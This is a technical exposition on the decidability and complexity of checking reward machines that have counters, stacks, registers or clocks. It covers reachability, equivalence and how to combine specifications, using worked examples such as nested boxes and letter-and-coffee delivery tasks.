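CaRet adds nesting. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan (2004) introduced it in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns* to verify programs whose procedures call one another. Labels mark some steps as calls and others as returns, and the operator Xᵃ ("abstract next") jumps from a call to its matching return. For the robot that opens nested boxes, opening a box is a call and closing one is a return. The formula

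G((open ∧ red) → Xᵃ(close ∧ red))

requires a red lid on every red box. If the robot opens a red box and then a blue one inside it, Xᵃ jumps over the opening and closing of the blue box to the step that closes the red one. No finite automaton can do this for boxes of any depth.

Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan proved that an algorithm can check CaRet formulas against any model with a finite set of states and one stack. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the formula, as for ordinary LTL. Satisfiability is also decidable, because a single such model can generate every possible sequence of labels.

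CaRet formulas also translate into machines with a stack. Because the labels determine when such a machine pushes and pops, it can be made deterministic, though the deterministic version may be exponentially larger. A pushdown reward machine could therefore give a reward for any task specified in CaRet over finite sequences.

The reverse is not true, because a pushdown reward machine can push on an event at one point and pop on the same event at another. In the task with letters and coffees, whether a coffee pushes or pops depends on whether letters or coffees are ahead in the count. No fixed marking of letters and coffees as calls and returns reproduces this, so CaRet can express the task only if the robot has to collect all the letters first. The maze task needs a small change to the labelling function, which has to track whether the agent has found the treasure, because a move is a call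 during the search and a return on the way back.

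## Checking whether the reward can ever be paid

For a finite reward machine, a graph search can determine whether any sequence of events earns the reward, and it stops once it has visited every state. A machine with a counter or a stack has infinitely many configurations, so the same search may run forever. Another algorithm works for some kinds of memory, but for others the problem is undecidable.

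The check covers only the machine, not the environment's probabilities. It tests whether some sequence of events leads to a transition that gives the reward, and whether every environment step finishes. A machine with silent transitions may keep taking them without ever reading the next event, which makes the training program hang.

This check allows any label to come next, so the search can pick whichever label it needs. In the A-B-C task (N As, then B, then N Cs), the machine in u0 can keep counting or move to u1, and the search tries both. A deterministic machine that reads labels can therefore be checked as a nondeterministic machine without input. Conversely, Ibarra and McQuillan (2017) note that a nondeterministic machine becomes deterministic if its input specifies which transition to take, so the check is decidable for both versions or for neither. Most of the theory deals with nondeterministic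 machines, and its results carry over to reward machines.

### One counter

With one counter, an algorithm can decide whether the machine can ever reach a reward, even if the machine can test the counter for zero. Haase, Kreutzer and colleagues (2009) showed in *Reachability in Succinct and Parametric One-Counter Automata* that the problem's difficulty depends on how the constants are written. In unary, where the number 5 takes five symbols, the problem is NL-complete, like finding a path in a finite directed graph. In binary it is NP-complete, so an algorithm can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time on every input.

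Binary notation makes the problem harder because a machine with a short description can require a very long run. For example, suppose a machine has a loop that adds 1 to a counter and a single transition that subtracts 2²⁰, and it gives its reward when the counter returns to zero. The constant has only 21 binary digits, but the shortest run that earns the reward contains 1,048,576 additions.

Haase and colleagues record only how often such a run uses each transition, which here takes two numbers, instead of writing the run out. These counts must fit together into a path that changes the counter by the right total. The counts do not give the order of the transitions, and some orders would take the counter below zero. Haase and colleagues solve this problem by dividing the run into at most three parts, each with counts that an algorithm can verify.

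Zero tests add little computation. If a run passes the same zero test twice, the machine is in the same configuration both times, so the steps in between can be cut out. A shortest run therefore uses each zero test at most once, and the algorithm only has to guess their order and solve the stretches between them.

The proof that this check is NP-hard uses the subset-sum problem. Suppose a robot passes bundles of 6, 10 and 14 letters, can take or leave each bundle, and earns the reward only for exactly 15 letters. All eight possible totals are even, so the robot can never earn the reward. With n bundles there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a shortcut like noticing that every total is even is not always available.

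Another result in the same paper helps a designer who has not yet chosen a constant. Haase and colleagues let transitions add or subtract an unknown whole number, and prove that an algorithm can decide whether some value of that number makes the target reachable.

### Two counters with zero tests

With two counters that the machine can test for zero, reachability of reward is undecidable. Marvin Minsky's proof from the 1960s that two counters can simulate any computer program uses only three instructions: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or jump elsewhere if the counter is zero, and halt. Each of them translates directly into transitions of a counting reward automaton (CRA). Take this program, with both counters starting at zero:

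1. Add 1 to counter 1 and go to instruction 2.
2. If counter 1 is zero, go to instruction 4. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to instruction 3.
3. Add 1 to counter 2 and go to instruction 2.
4. Halt.

The CRA has one state for each instruction and starts in u1.

| State | Counter 1 | Change to the counters | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | any | (+1, 0) | u2 | 0 |
| u2 | zero | (0, 0) | u4 | 0 |
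| u2 | non-zero | (−1, 0) | u3 | 0 |
| u3 | any | (0, +1) | u2 | 0 |
| u4 | any | (0, 0) | terminal | 1 |

The machine passes through u1, u2, u3, u2 and u4 and outputs the reward on its fifth transition. If instruction 3 adds 1 to counter 1 instead of counter 2, the machine alternates between u2 and u3 forever and never outputs the reward.

In general, the CRA gives its reward if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can therefore decide whether an arbitrary two-counter CRA ever gives its reward, because it would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Even a single case can be hard. For example, if a program goes through the even numbers above 2 and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, the corresponding CRA gives its reward if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

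Banning silent transitions does not make this check decidable, although it does affect which tasks a CRA can express. Each transition in the table can read an event, such as the tick of a clock, instead of being silent. The machine then executes one instruction per tick rather than running the whole program within one environment step. The reward arrives later, but the check covers event sequences of any length, so the answer is the same. A model of the environment doesn't make the check decidable either, since the construction works even in an environment with a single cell and a tick at every step.

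### Counters without zero tests

Minsky's programs depend on zero tests. A machine with counters but no zero tests is a vector addition system with states (VASS). Its transitions add constants to the counters, and it cannot take a transition that would make a counter negative.

Many reward machines are closer to this form than they look, because only zero tests on a path to the reward matter. The search can ignore a zero test that leads only to a failure state, and a VASS can test for a non-zero value by subtracting 1 and adding it back.

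The remaining check depends on whether the reward requires minimum counter values or exact ones. "Finish with at least three letters" is a coverability question, meaning that extra letters never prevent the reward. An algorithm can answer it by working backwards. To finish with at least three letters, the robot needs at least two before it collects the last one, at least one before that, and at least zero before that, which the starting configuration satisfies. The algorithm stores only the smallest sufficient values, and it always stops because a list of smallest values cannot grow forever.

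Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the machine. In *Coverability in VASS Revisited*, Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues (2023) proved that if a machine of size n with d counters can reach its target, it can do so in at most n to the power 2^O(d) transitions. This matches a lower bound from 1976. When the number of counters is fixed and constants are written in unary, the problem is only NL-complete. Künnemann and colleagues also note that many tools use the backward method and work well in practice.

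"Finish with no letters and no parcels left" requires exact values. As Künnemann and colleagues explain, this amounts to allowing one zero test per counter, at the end. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that the exact question is decidable, but its complexity remained open for another forty years. Czerwiński and Orlikowski's *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) and independent work by Jérôme Leroux showed that the problem is Ackermann-complete. The Ackermann function is defined using a sequence of ever faster-growing functions. F₁(n) is 2n, and each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from 1. F₂(n) is therefore 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos. The Ackermann function takes the nth function at n. Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

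A few zero tests at the end can have such an effect because a machine can use them to check many earlier ones. Suppose a counter c never exceeds 3, and a second counter c′ always holds 3 − c. Two further counters hold a budget. To test whether c is zero, the machine does the following:

1. It subtracts 2 from the first budget counter.
2. It moves units from c′ to c, subtracting 1 from the second budget counter for each.
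3. It moves units from c back to c′, again subtracting 1 from the second budget counter for each.

If c is zero, the machine can move three units each way, which uses up 6 from the second budget counter. If c is 1, it can move only two units out and three back, which uses up 5. The second budget counter starts with three units for every unit in the first, so both can reach zero at the end only if the tested counter was zero at every test. Czerwiński and Orlikowski build machines that create such budgets with enormous limits in place of 3, and so simulate zero tests on counters up to those limits.

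Reward machines rarely need many counters, and the exact question has much lower complexity with only a few. Czerwiński and Orlikowski report that with two counters it is NL-complete when constants are written in unary and PSPACE-complete when they are written in binary. For three counters, a 2026 preprint cited in *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) gives an upper bound of exponential space. For a larger fixed number d of counters, according to *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026), the known lower bound is around level d/2 of the sequence of functions above, and the upper bound is at level d.

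*Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (2026) notes that the exact question remains decidable and Ackermann-complete with a restricted form of zero test during the run.

### Counters that change direction a limited number of times

Another restriction allows any number of zero tests but limits how often a counter can switch between rising and falling. In the A-B-C task the counter rises during the As and falls during the Cs, so it switches once. Ibarra (1978) introduced this restriction in *Reversal-bounded multicounter machines and their decision problems* and proved that an algorithm can decide whether such a machine, with any number of counters, accepts at least one input.

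Limiting how often a counter can switch between rising and falling makes its zero tests predictable. A rising counter that has left zero stays above zero, and a falling counter that has reached zero stays there. Each test can therefore change its result only a limited number of times, and the machine's state can track these changes. The remaining problem is choosing how many times to use each transition, which leads to linear equations in whole numbers.

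Suppose a designer adds a second condition to the A-B-C task by mistake. The number of Cs now has to equal the number of As and also be twice that number. One counter adds 1 for each A, another adds 2, and both subtract 1 for each C. With a As and c Cs, the machine pays only if

a − c = 0, 2a − c = 0 and a ≥ 1.

The first two equations give a = 0, which contradicts the third condition, so the machine never gives the reward. Trying one A, then two, then three, and so on would never prove this.

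*Unboundedness problems for machines with reversal-bounded counters* (Baumann, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) shows that deciding whether such a machine accepts infinitely many sequences is NP-complete when the limit on reversals is written in unary. Deciding whether the reward can be reached is therefore also in NP, because a machine that accepts any further events after the reward accepts infinitely many sequences exactly when it accepts at least one.

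The task "deliver as many coffees as you collected letters" breaks the restriction if letters and coffees can come in any order, because the counter may change direction any number of times. *Counter Machines* (Ibarra, Su and colleagues, 2000) shows that the check remains decidable with one unrestricted counter and any number of restricted ones. A designer can therefore add a parcel count to the coffee task and keep the check decidable, as long as the robot collects all the parcels before it delivers any.

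### One stack

A machine with one stack can store far more than a machine with one counter, but checking whether it can reach a reward takes only polynomial time. *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (Carayol and Hague, 2014) surveys the standard method, saturation. Saturation relies on Richard Büchi's theorem that a finite automaton can always describe the set of stack contents a machine can reach, even if that set is infinite. A finite automaton can also describe the configurations from which the machine can still reach a given target.

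For example, a robot opens any number of doors, presses a button, closes them all and reports at the exit. The reward machine for this task has working states u0 and u1 and a terminal state u2. Its stack holds one D for each open door, above the bottom marker Z.

1. In u0 with Z on top, opening a door pushes D.
2. In u0 with D on top, opening a door pushes another D.
3. In u0 with D on top, pressing the button moves the machine to u1 and leaves the stack unchanged.
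4. In u1 with D on top, closing a door pops D.
5. In u1 with Z on top, reporting at the exit moves the machine to u2 and pays 1.

Saturation builds an automaton that reads a stack from top to bottom, starting from the machine's current state, and accepts if the machine can still earn the reward. At first, the automaton has a single arrow, labelled Z, from u2 to an accepting state s. The algorithm then applies one rule until it can add no more arrows. The rule applies to each machine transition that goes from a state p to a state q and replaces the top stack symbol A with a string w. If existing arrows lead from q to some state r along w, the algorithm adds an arrow labelled A from p to r.

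| Transition | Existing arrows | New arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | u2 to s on Z | u1 to s on Z |
| 4 | none needed, because w is empty | u1 to u1 on D |
| 3 | u1 to u1 on D | u0 to u1 on D |
| 1 | u0 to u1 on D, then u1 to s on Z | u0 to s on Z |

Transition 2 adds no new arrow, because the one it gives already exists. The last arrow in the table shows that the machine can reach the reward from its starting configuration, with Z alone on the stack. Reading the steps back shows that the shortest sequence is to open a door, press the button, close the door and report.

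An arrow from machine state u0 to state u1 on D means that the machine can start in u0 with a D on top of the stack and reach u1 with that D gone, without touching anything below it. This is true whatever is below the D, so the algorithm never has to list stacks.

Suppose the button also pushes a marker T, and the designer forgot to add a transition that pops it. The algorithm adds the first two arrows in the table as before. Transition 3 now requires a path from u1 along T and then D, but no arrow has the label T. The algorithm therefore stops after those two arrows, which proves that no event sequence, however long, earns the reward. A search that tried event sequences one by one would never stop, because it could always open more doors.

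The algorithm must stop because the number of possible arrows is finite. Varricchione and colleagues' maze machine has four states, and its stack needs five symbols, including the bottom marker. Each arrow starts at one of the four states, carries one of the five symbols, and ends at one of the four states or at s, so there are at most 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 arrows.

The finished automaton is also useful during training. It accepts every configuration from which the reward is still possible, so the training program can run it on the current stack and end an episode as soon as the automaton rejects that stack. Carayol and Hague list several software model checkers that implement saturation and mention a variant that returns the sequence of transitions leading to the target.

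### A stack combined with counters

Adding a counter with zero tests to a machine with a stack makes it undecidable whether the reward can ever be given. The stack can serve as a second counter, so Minsky's construction for two-counter machines applies.

For machines with a stack and counters that can't be tested for zero, the question of whether the reward can ever be reached stayed open for decades. Guttenberg, Keskin and Meyer (2025) proved in *PVASS Reachability is Decidable* that an algorithm can answer it for any number of counters. The algorithm's running time is Hyper-Ackermann, which grows even faster than the Ackermann function, and they write that other researchers have conjectured this to be optimal.

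The check takes far less computation when each counter can switch between increasing and decreasing only a limited number of times. Baumann and colleagues show that deciding whether a machine accepts infinitely many sequences remains NP-complete when a stack is added to counters restricted in this way. For example, a robot might have to close nested boxes in the right order and deliver as many letters as it collected. If it collects all the letters before it delivers any, the letter counter changes direction only once and this result applies. If it can alternate between collecting and delivering, the number of changes has no limit. The result of Guttenberg and colleagues then applies if the machine tests the letter counter for zero only at the end, but no general algorithm exists for machines that also test it along the way.

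### Steps that never finish

A pushdown reward machine (pdRM) can loop on silent transitions even if it is deterministic. For example, when D is on top of the stack, a silent transition may push another D above it and stay in the same state. The machine then never reads another label, so Varricchione and colleagues' bound on the stack height does not apply to it.

For one stack, an algorithm can find all such loops in polynomial time. It builds a graph in which each node is a pair of a machine state and a top stack symbol. An edge runs from one node to another if silent moves can take the machine from the first to the second without going below the original top symbol. If the graph has a cycle, the machine can repeat the same moves forever, whatever lies further down the stack. Saturation then determines whether any sequence of events brings the machine to that cycle.

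Whether a machine with two counters and zero tests can ever give a reward is undecidable. When the transitions of the CRA built from Minsky's program are silent, the CRA finishes its first environment step if and only if the program halts.

A designer can still guarantee that steps finish by making every silent loop subtract from some counter that nothing in the loop increases, and stop when that counter reaches zero. The loop that doubles a number by subtracting 1 from one counter and adding 2 to another satisfies this rule. A loop that only pops symbols from a stack also has to end.

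### Registers and clocks

A register can hold an address or a battery level, so a machine with even one register may have infinitely many configurations. But if the machine only checks whether values are equal, its behavior depends only on which registers hold equal values. For example, a machine that has stored addresses 7 and 9 behaves like one that has stored 12 and 40, apart from which addresses it uses. The number of these patterns is finite (5 for three filled registers and 52 for five), so a graph search over pairs of a state and a pattern can determine whether the machine can ever give the reward.

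For example, suppose a machine stores the address on the first letter in one register, then stores the address on the second letter in another register only if it is different. The machine gives a reward for a delivery whose address equals both. A delivery address can match the first register, the second or neither, but never both, so the search stops after a few patterns and shows that the reward can never be given.

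The same approach works if the machine compares real numbers by size. A pattern also records the order of the registers' values, which gives 13 patterns for three registers. *Reachability analysis of first-order definable pushdown systems* (2015) extends saturation to stacks whose symbols come from an infinite set. The method always stops if any fixed number of values can form only finitely many patterns and an algorithm can decide formulas about the values. Equality and the order of the real numbers both meet these conditions. Addition fails the first, because formulas that use it can distinguish the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and so on, which gives infinitely many patterns.

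Roy and colleagues use regions to reduce the changing clock values to finitely many cases too. A graph search over pairs of a machine state and a region then decides whether a timed reward machine can ever give a reward. According to *Parikh Images of Regular Languages* (2010), the problem is PSPACE-complete for whole-number time, even with only three clocks.

A search of the states alone can miss contradictions between clock conditions. For example, a machine might reset clock x in the mail room and clock y at the next door, then give a reward at the office if x ≤ 3 and y ≥ 5. The machine has a path of transitions to the reward, but y starts after x and so can never exceed it. With whole-number time, each clock has seven relevant values, so the search needs to check at most 49 combinations per state to find that none satisfies the guard.

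### Stopwatches and arithmetic

A stopwatch is a clock that the machine can pause. A designer might use stopwatches to require that a robot spend as much time charging as driving. If guards can compare stopwatches with each other, two of them can act as a counter. To add 1, the machine runs the first for one time unit, and to subtract 1, it runs the second. The counter is zero when the two show the same time. Minsky's construction needs two counters, so four stopwatches are enough to make reachability undecidable.

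In real time, the question is undecidable even if guards compare stopwatches only with constants, although the proof needs a more complicated encoding. With whole-number time and the same guards, adding a stopwatch does not make the question undecidable, because a stopwatch, like a clock, then needs only finitely many values.

If a machine can add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from it and compare it with zero, the register is a counter, so two such registers also make the question undecidable. A monitor in the Runtime Monitoring Language should report "false" as soon as no continuation can complete the task, but no program can always do this if the specification can apply these operations to two stored numbers without limit.

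Allowing a machine to compare its counters with each other can make halting undecidable, even if the counters never decrease. Ibarra and colleagues prove this for machines with three increasing counters, C₁, C₂ and T, where the only tests allowed are whether T equals C₁ and whether T equals C₂. Halting would be decidable if the machines could only test these counters for zero, because the counters never switch from increasing to decreasing.

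The proof represents a decreasing number as the difference between two increasing ones. If the simulated program's counter is 5, C₂ is 5 greater than T. To subtract 1, the machine adds 1 to T, and the simulated counter is zero when T equals C₂. Meanwhile, C₁ increases enough to represent the next number as its difference from T.

Ibarra and colleagues also give conditions under which the problem stays decidable with such comparisons. Two counters can be compared if each changes direction a limited number of times. With more than two, the number of switches between changing and standing still must also be limited. The three-counter proof breaks this stricter limit because its counters can start and stop any number of times.

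### Searching to a fixed depth

If no algorithm covers a machine, the designer can still search all sequences up to some depth d. The depth should count machine transitions, including silent ones, because a search that counts environment steps could get stuck inside a single step. If the search finds a sequence that reaches the reward, the designer has proof that the reward is reachable and can replay the sequence. If it finds none, the designer can conclude only that no sequence of up to d transitions reaches the reward.

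The search should merge label sequences that lead to the same configuration. Within 100 transitions, a CRA with three states and two counters that change by at most 1 per transition can reach at most 30,603 configurations, far fewer than the number of label sequences. Merging helps much less for a stack with several symbols, but saturation makes the search unnecessary in that case.

A sequence that earns the reward may be slightly or much longer than the chosen search depth. In the task where the agent has to go to D instead of C after at least M As and then a B, setting M = 1,000,000 means that earning the reward for D requires 1,000,002 events. A search to depth 1,000 would find only the reward for C, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the reward for D can never be earned.

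For some machines, there is a known search depth that is always sufficient. Künnemann and colleagues give such a bound for coverability, although it is usually far too large to search in practice. For machines with two counters and zero tests, no formula or program can compute a sufficient depth, because searching to that depth would decide an undecidable question.

If training episodes have a fixed horizon, such as 100 steps, and the machine makes one transition per step, a search to depth 100 covers everything that can happen in an episode. If the search finds no way to earn the reward, no agent can earn it in training, though the specification might still be satisfiable in a longer episode.

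Limiting how often each counter can switch between increasing and decreasing gives a stronger search. The designer can ask whether a machine can give the reward with at most one such reversal per counter, then at most two, and so on. Each question is decidable and covers infinitely many sequences, including the one with a million As. A negative answer does not rule out a reward on runs with more reversals.

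To prove that a reward is out of reach, the designer needs a different kind of argument. One option is to make the machine more permissive by ignoring its zero tests and letting its counters fall below zero. Guttenberg and colleagues allow negative counts inside their algorithm, because integer linear programming can then determine whether the reward is reachable. If even the permissive machine cannot give the reward, the original cannot either, as with the two contradictory equations for the A-B-C task. If the permissive machine can give it, the test is inconclusive, since the run may depend on a negative count.

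Another option is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every transition and rules out the reward. For the bundles of 6, 10 and 14 letters, the invariant is that the total is even. Leroux showed that for counters without zero tests, an invariant in linear arithmetic exists whenever the reward is unreachable. A program can therefore search for a run that reaches the reward and an invariant at the same time, and one of the searches will succeed. With two zero-tested counters, some machines never reach the reward and have no such invariant, so both searches can run forever.

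## Checking whether two specifications agree and combining them

Designers compare two reward machines to check that a rewritten version still rewards the same behaviour, and combine two machines when one agent has two tasks. With finite machines, both comparing and combining start by running the two machines side by side on the same labels. Machines with unbounded memory can also run side by side, but the combined machine may be too powerful for any algorithm to analyse.

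### Multiplying finite machines and pruning the result

*Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) builds a multi-objective reward machine from several ordinary ones. The machine combines the states of its components as a conjunction does, but it outputs a list of rewards, one per objective, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much weight to give each objective.

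The test environment is a 5 × 5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewards pressing A, B, B and the other rewards pressing B, A, A. After giving its reward, a machine can end the episode, continue without giving further rewards, or start over. Three working states are enough to track progress through a sequence, but the version that continues without further rewards needs a fourth for the time after the reward.

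| A-B-B machine | B-A-A machine | All combinations | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends the episode | ends the episode | 9 | 5 |
| pays once | pays once | 16 | 10 |
| ends the episode | starts over | 9 | 5 |
| pays once | starts over | 12 | 8 |
| starts over | starts over | 9 | 5 |

Many combinations cannot occur. For example, the agent cannot have just made the first press of both sequences, because its last press would have to be both A and B. The construction leaves these out because it adds only combinations it can reach. This also shortens training, because counterfactual training (CRM) makes one update per working state.

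Aronis and colleagues trained agents to find the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on the other. When A-B-B earned a reward once and B-A-A earned one repeatedly, the agent with CRM found the whole front, while the agent without it found only a couple of points. Training took 4.6 minutes with CRM and 1.0 minute without it.

The combined machine ends the episode as soon as any component does. Combining the mail machine with a coffee machine this way would end the episode at the first delivery, so the robot could never complete both tasks. Each component should instead give its reward once and let the episode continue.

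Combining minimal machines can also produce equivalent states when one of them ends the episode, contrary to the paper's claim that this never happens. Suppose a route machine rewards visiting the mail room, the office and the charger in that order, and an office machine rewards reaching the office and ends the episode there. The route machine must store whether the robot has visited the mail room. In the combined machine, this information doesn't affect the reward, because the episode ends before the robot can go on to the charger. A designer should therefore minimise the combined machine.

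### Three questions about a combined machine

Once two machines run side by side, a search of the combined machine can answer three questions:

- **Equivalence:** is there a sequence on which their rewards differ?
- **Inclusion:** is there a sequence that the new machine rewards and the old one does not? There should be none if the designer has only added conditions.
- **Compatibility:** is there a sequence that both machines reward?

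All three are reachability questions, so an algorithm can answer them whenever reachability is decidable for the combined machine. That machine may be of a more powerful type than its components.

### Pooling counters

Combining two counting reward automata (CRAs) keeps the counters of both, so machines with k and l counters give one with k + l. Combining two one-counter machines therefore gives a two-counter machine, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a two-counter machine ever gives a reward.

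No method can avoid this problem. Suppose the events are a log of a two-counter program's run, including the result of every zero test. A CRA with one counter can recompute the program's first counter and reject the log if a test result is wrong. A second CRA can do the same for the other counter. Both also check the order of the instructions and give a reward when the program halts. An algorithm can check each CRA alone, but a log earns both rewards only if it records a correct run that halts. An algorithm that decided whether two one-counter tasks are compatible would therefore also decide whether a two-counter program halts, which no algorithm can do in general. *Regular Separability of One Counter Automata* (2017) also encodes a two-counter machine in a pair of one-counter automata.

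Inclusion, which means that machine Q accepts every sequence that machine P accepts, is undecidable for the same reason. If Q is deterministic and accepts or rejects every sequence, it has an opposite, which accepts exactly the sequences that Q rejects. Inclusion then holds exactly when P is incompatible with the opposite of Q. *On History-Deterministic One-Counter Nets* (2022) credits the undecidability of inclusion to Leslie Valiant's thesis.

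Equivalence, however, is decidable for deterministic machines with one counter. Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013), in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete*, proved that if two such machines differ, some sequence of polynomial length distinguishes them. A search up to that length meets only polynomially many pairs of configurations. The result also covers machines with silent transitions. Böhm and colleagues did not calculate the polynomial, so a designer would have to work it out from the proof before using it as a search depth.

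The length of the shortest sequence that separates two machines is polynomial in their size only if each constant adds its full value to that size, not its number of digits. Take the threshold task, in which the agent must go to C after fewer than M As and a B, and to D otherwise. The machines for M = 100 and M = 101 have four working states each and differ in one constant. The shortest sequence that separates them has 100 As, a B, and then a C or a D, 102 events in all. Böhm and colleagues' machines change the counter by at most 1 per transition, so adding 99 takes about a hundred states.

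Their method also decides whether a one-counter machine has an equivalent finite machine. Once the designer has written the task as a one-counter machine, a program can answer this question, whereas the Myhill–Nerode test requires a proof by hand. Richard Stearns proved in 1967 that the question is also decidable for deterministic machines with a stack.

A counter may be worth keeping even if an equivalent finite machine exists, because the finite machine can be much larger. In an example adapted from Böhm and colleagues, a robot collects parcels and then presses one of ten buttons. Each button stands for a different one of the first ten primes, 2 to 29, and gives a reward if the number of parcels is divisible by that prime. A finite machine has to track the remainders for all ten primes, which have 6,469,693,230 combinations. A one-counter machine needs only about 130 states. It stores the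 number of parcels and, after the button press, counts down with silent transitions to find the remainder.

Equivalence is also undecidable for machines with two counters and zero tests. Checking whether such a machine is equivalent to one that never gives a reward would decide whether the machine can ever give a reward, which is an undecidable reachability problem.

All three checks remain decidable if each counter switches between increasing and decreasing only a limited number of times, because combining the two specifications' counters in one machine preserves that limit. A designer can therefore compare two versions of the A-B-C task or test them for conflicts. A designer can also combine the A-B-C task with "deliver as many coffees as you collected letters", because reachability stays decidable when one counter is unrestricted and the others are limited in this way.

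### Comparing and combining stacks

For machines with a stack, a search in order of length finds any difference that exists, but confirming that two machines agree on infinitely many sequences is harder. Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata and received the 2002 Gödel Prize for this result, according to *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (2010). Equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic pushdown automata, as Jančar notes in *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018). Pushdown reward machines (pdRMs) are deterministic by definition, so Sénizergues's result applies to them.

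The result gives little guidance on running time. When Böhm and colleagues reviewed the problem in 2013, the best upper bound was a primitive recursive function, which can still grow extremely fast, while the best lower bound did not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. They report a much lower upper bound, coNP, for machines that switch between pushing and popping a limited number of times. The maze task with one treasure meets this condition, because the machine pushes during the search and pops on the way back.

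A designer can also compare a pdRM with a one-counter CRA by first translating the CRA into a pdRM with the method of Varricchione and colleagues. Inclusion and compatibility are undecidable for pdRMs because a stack can serve as a counter.

Two tasks may each have a pdRM but no pdRM that combines them. Suppose a robot must deliver as many coffees as it collected letters, and as many parcels as it delivered coffees. A pdRM can express either condition alone. But if all the letters come first, then the coffees, then the parcels, the machine pops one symbol per coffee to compare coffees with letters. The stack is then empty when the first parcel is delivered, and the machine no longer has the number of coffees to compare with the parcels.

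The pumping lemma for stack machines rules out every other method. Any sufficiently long sequence that a stack machine accepts contains two pieces, close together and not both empty, that can be repeated the same number of times to give another sequence the machine accepts. If the sequence has enough letters, coffees and parcels, the two pieces are too close together to contain all three kinds of event. Repeating them makes the three numbers unequal, but the machine would still have to accept the result.

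An agent can still train on both tasks by running two pdRMs side by side, each with its own stack. But two stacks can simulate any program, so no general algorithm can check the combined specification. Two counters are enough for this pair of tasks.

A pdRM combines with an ordinary reward machine without these problems. Each state of the combined machine is a pair, one state from each machine, and the pdRM's stack is unchanged. When the pdRM makes a silent transition, the ordinary machine stays in its current state. Because there is still only one stack, saturation can check reachability in polynomial time. For example, a designer can check whether every route that earns the maze reward passes a charging station by combining the maze machine with a two-state machine that accepts only routes that don't visit the station, then searching for a route that earns the reward.

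### Letting the event decide when to push

The letter and parcel conditions require opposite stack operations when a coffee arrives. A machine pops to compare coffees with letters, but pushes to compare parcels with coffees. In *Visibly Pushdown Languages*, Alur and Madhusudan (2005) study machines in which such conflicts cannot occur. The designer of a visibly pushdown automaton divides all events into calls, returns and local events. The automaton pushes one symbol at every call, pops one at every return unless the stack is empty, and leaves the stack alone at local events. Its transition rules still specify the next state and which symbol to push.

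Two automata with the same division of events push and pop at the same moments, so their stacks always have the same height. A combined automaton therefore needs only one stack, whose symbols are pairs.

For example, the robot that opens nested boxes has to close each box with a lid of the right colour. In another task, the light must be in the same state when the robot closes a box as when it opened it. The automaton for the lids pushes a colour, and the automaton for the light pushes "on" or "off". Z marks the bottom of the combined stack.

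| Event | Combined stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| (start, light on) | Z |
| open red box | (red, on), Z |
| switch light off | (red, on), Z |
| open blue box | (blue, off), (red, on), Z |
| close with blue lid | (red, on), Z |
| switch light on | (red, on), Z |
| close with red lid | Z |

Both pairs match the lid and the light when the robot closes the box, so the sequence satisfies both tasks.

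Alur and Madhusudan proved that visibly pushdown tasks are closed under "both", "either" and "not", meaning that the result always has a visibly pushdown automaton with the same division of events. Deterministic pushdown automata in general are closed only under "not". Inclusion and compatibility also become decidable for visibly pushdown automata. Inclusion is EXPTIME-complete for nondeterministic ones, so checking it takes exponential time in the worst case. Reward machines are deterministic, so a program can check inclusion in polynomial time by negating one machine, combining it with the other and searching the result.

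### Does the maze task fit?

The maze machine is not visibly pushdown, because the same move pushes before the agent finds the treasure and pops afterwards. Dividing the moves differently into calls and returns doesn't help. If "up" is a call and "down" is a return, the automaton can handle a route that goes up n times to the treasure and then down n times. But if the agent first goes down n times, the automaton pops an empty stack and can store only a bounded amount of information about n in its state. Swapping the two causes the same problem for routes that start upwards. If both moves are calls, the automaton never pops what it has pushed, and if neither is a call, it never pushes anything.

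As with CaRet, the labelling function can solve this by tagging outward moves as calls and moves on the way back as returns. A two-state reward machine can check that the tags change at the right moment. The maze task can then combine with any other task that divides moves into calls and returns in the same way. For example, a second task might require the agent to leave every door on its way back as it found it on the way out.

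Alur and Madhusudan show that tagging each event with its stack operation works for every pushdown automaton, but the tags may be hard to compute. If letters and coffees can come in any order, the labelling function would have to keep the count itself, so the checks would not test the most error-prone part of the specification.

### Smallest machines with a stack

A finite reward machine has a unique smallest version, which a program can find in polynomial time. *Minimization of visibly pushdown automata is NP-complete* (Gauwin, Muscholl and Raskin, 2019) shows that a deterministic visibly pushdown automaton can have more than one smallest version, and that minimizing one is NP-complete.

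The reason is that the stack lets different subtasks share states. Suppose a robot has to scan a red box at least once before closing it. It may scan a blue box any number of times, including zero, but has to stamp it once at the end. With separate states, each colour needs two:

- For a red box, state 1 means "not yet scanned" and state 2 means "scanned".
- For a blue box, state 3 means "not yet stamped" and state 4 means "stamped".

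The automaton pushes the colour onto its stack when the robot opens a box and reads it again when the robot closes the box, so it doesn't have to store the colour in its state. States 2 and 3 can be merged because further scans leave both unchanged, or states 1 and 4 can be merged instead. Either way, three states are enough for the two subtasks, but the resulting automata differ.

With many subtasks, finding the best way to share states is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match. If the designer fixes in advance which subtasks may share states, some restricted forms of automaton have a unique smallest version that a program can find in polynomial time. That version may be exponentially larger than the smallest unrestricted automaton.

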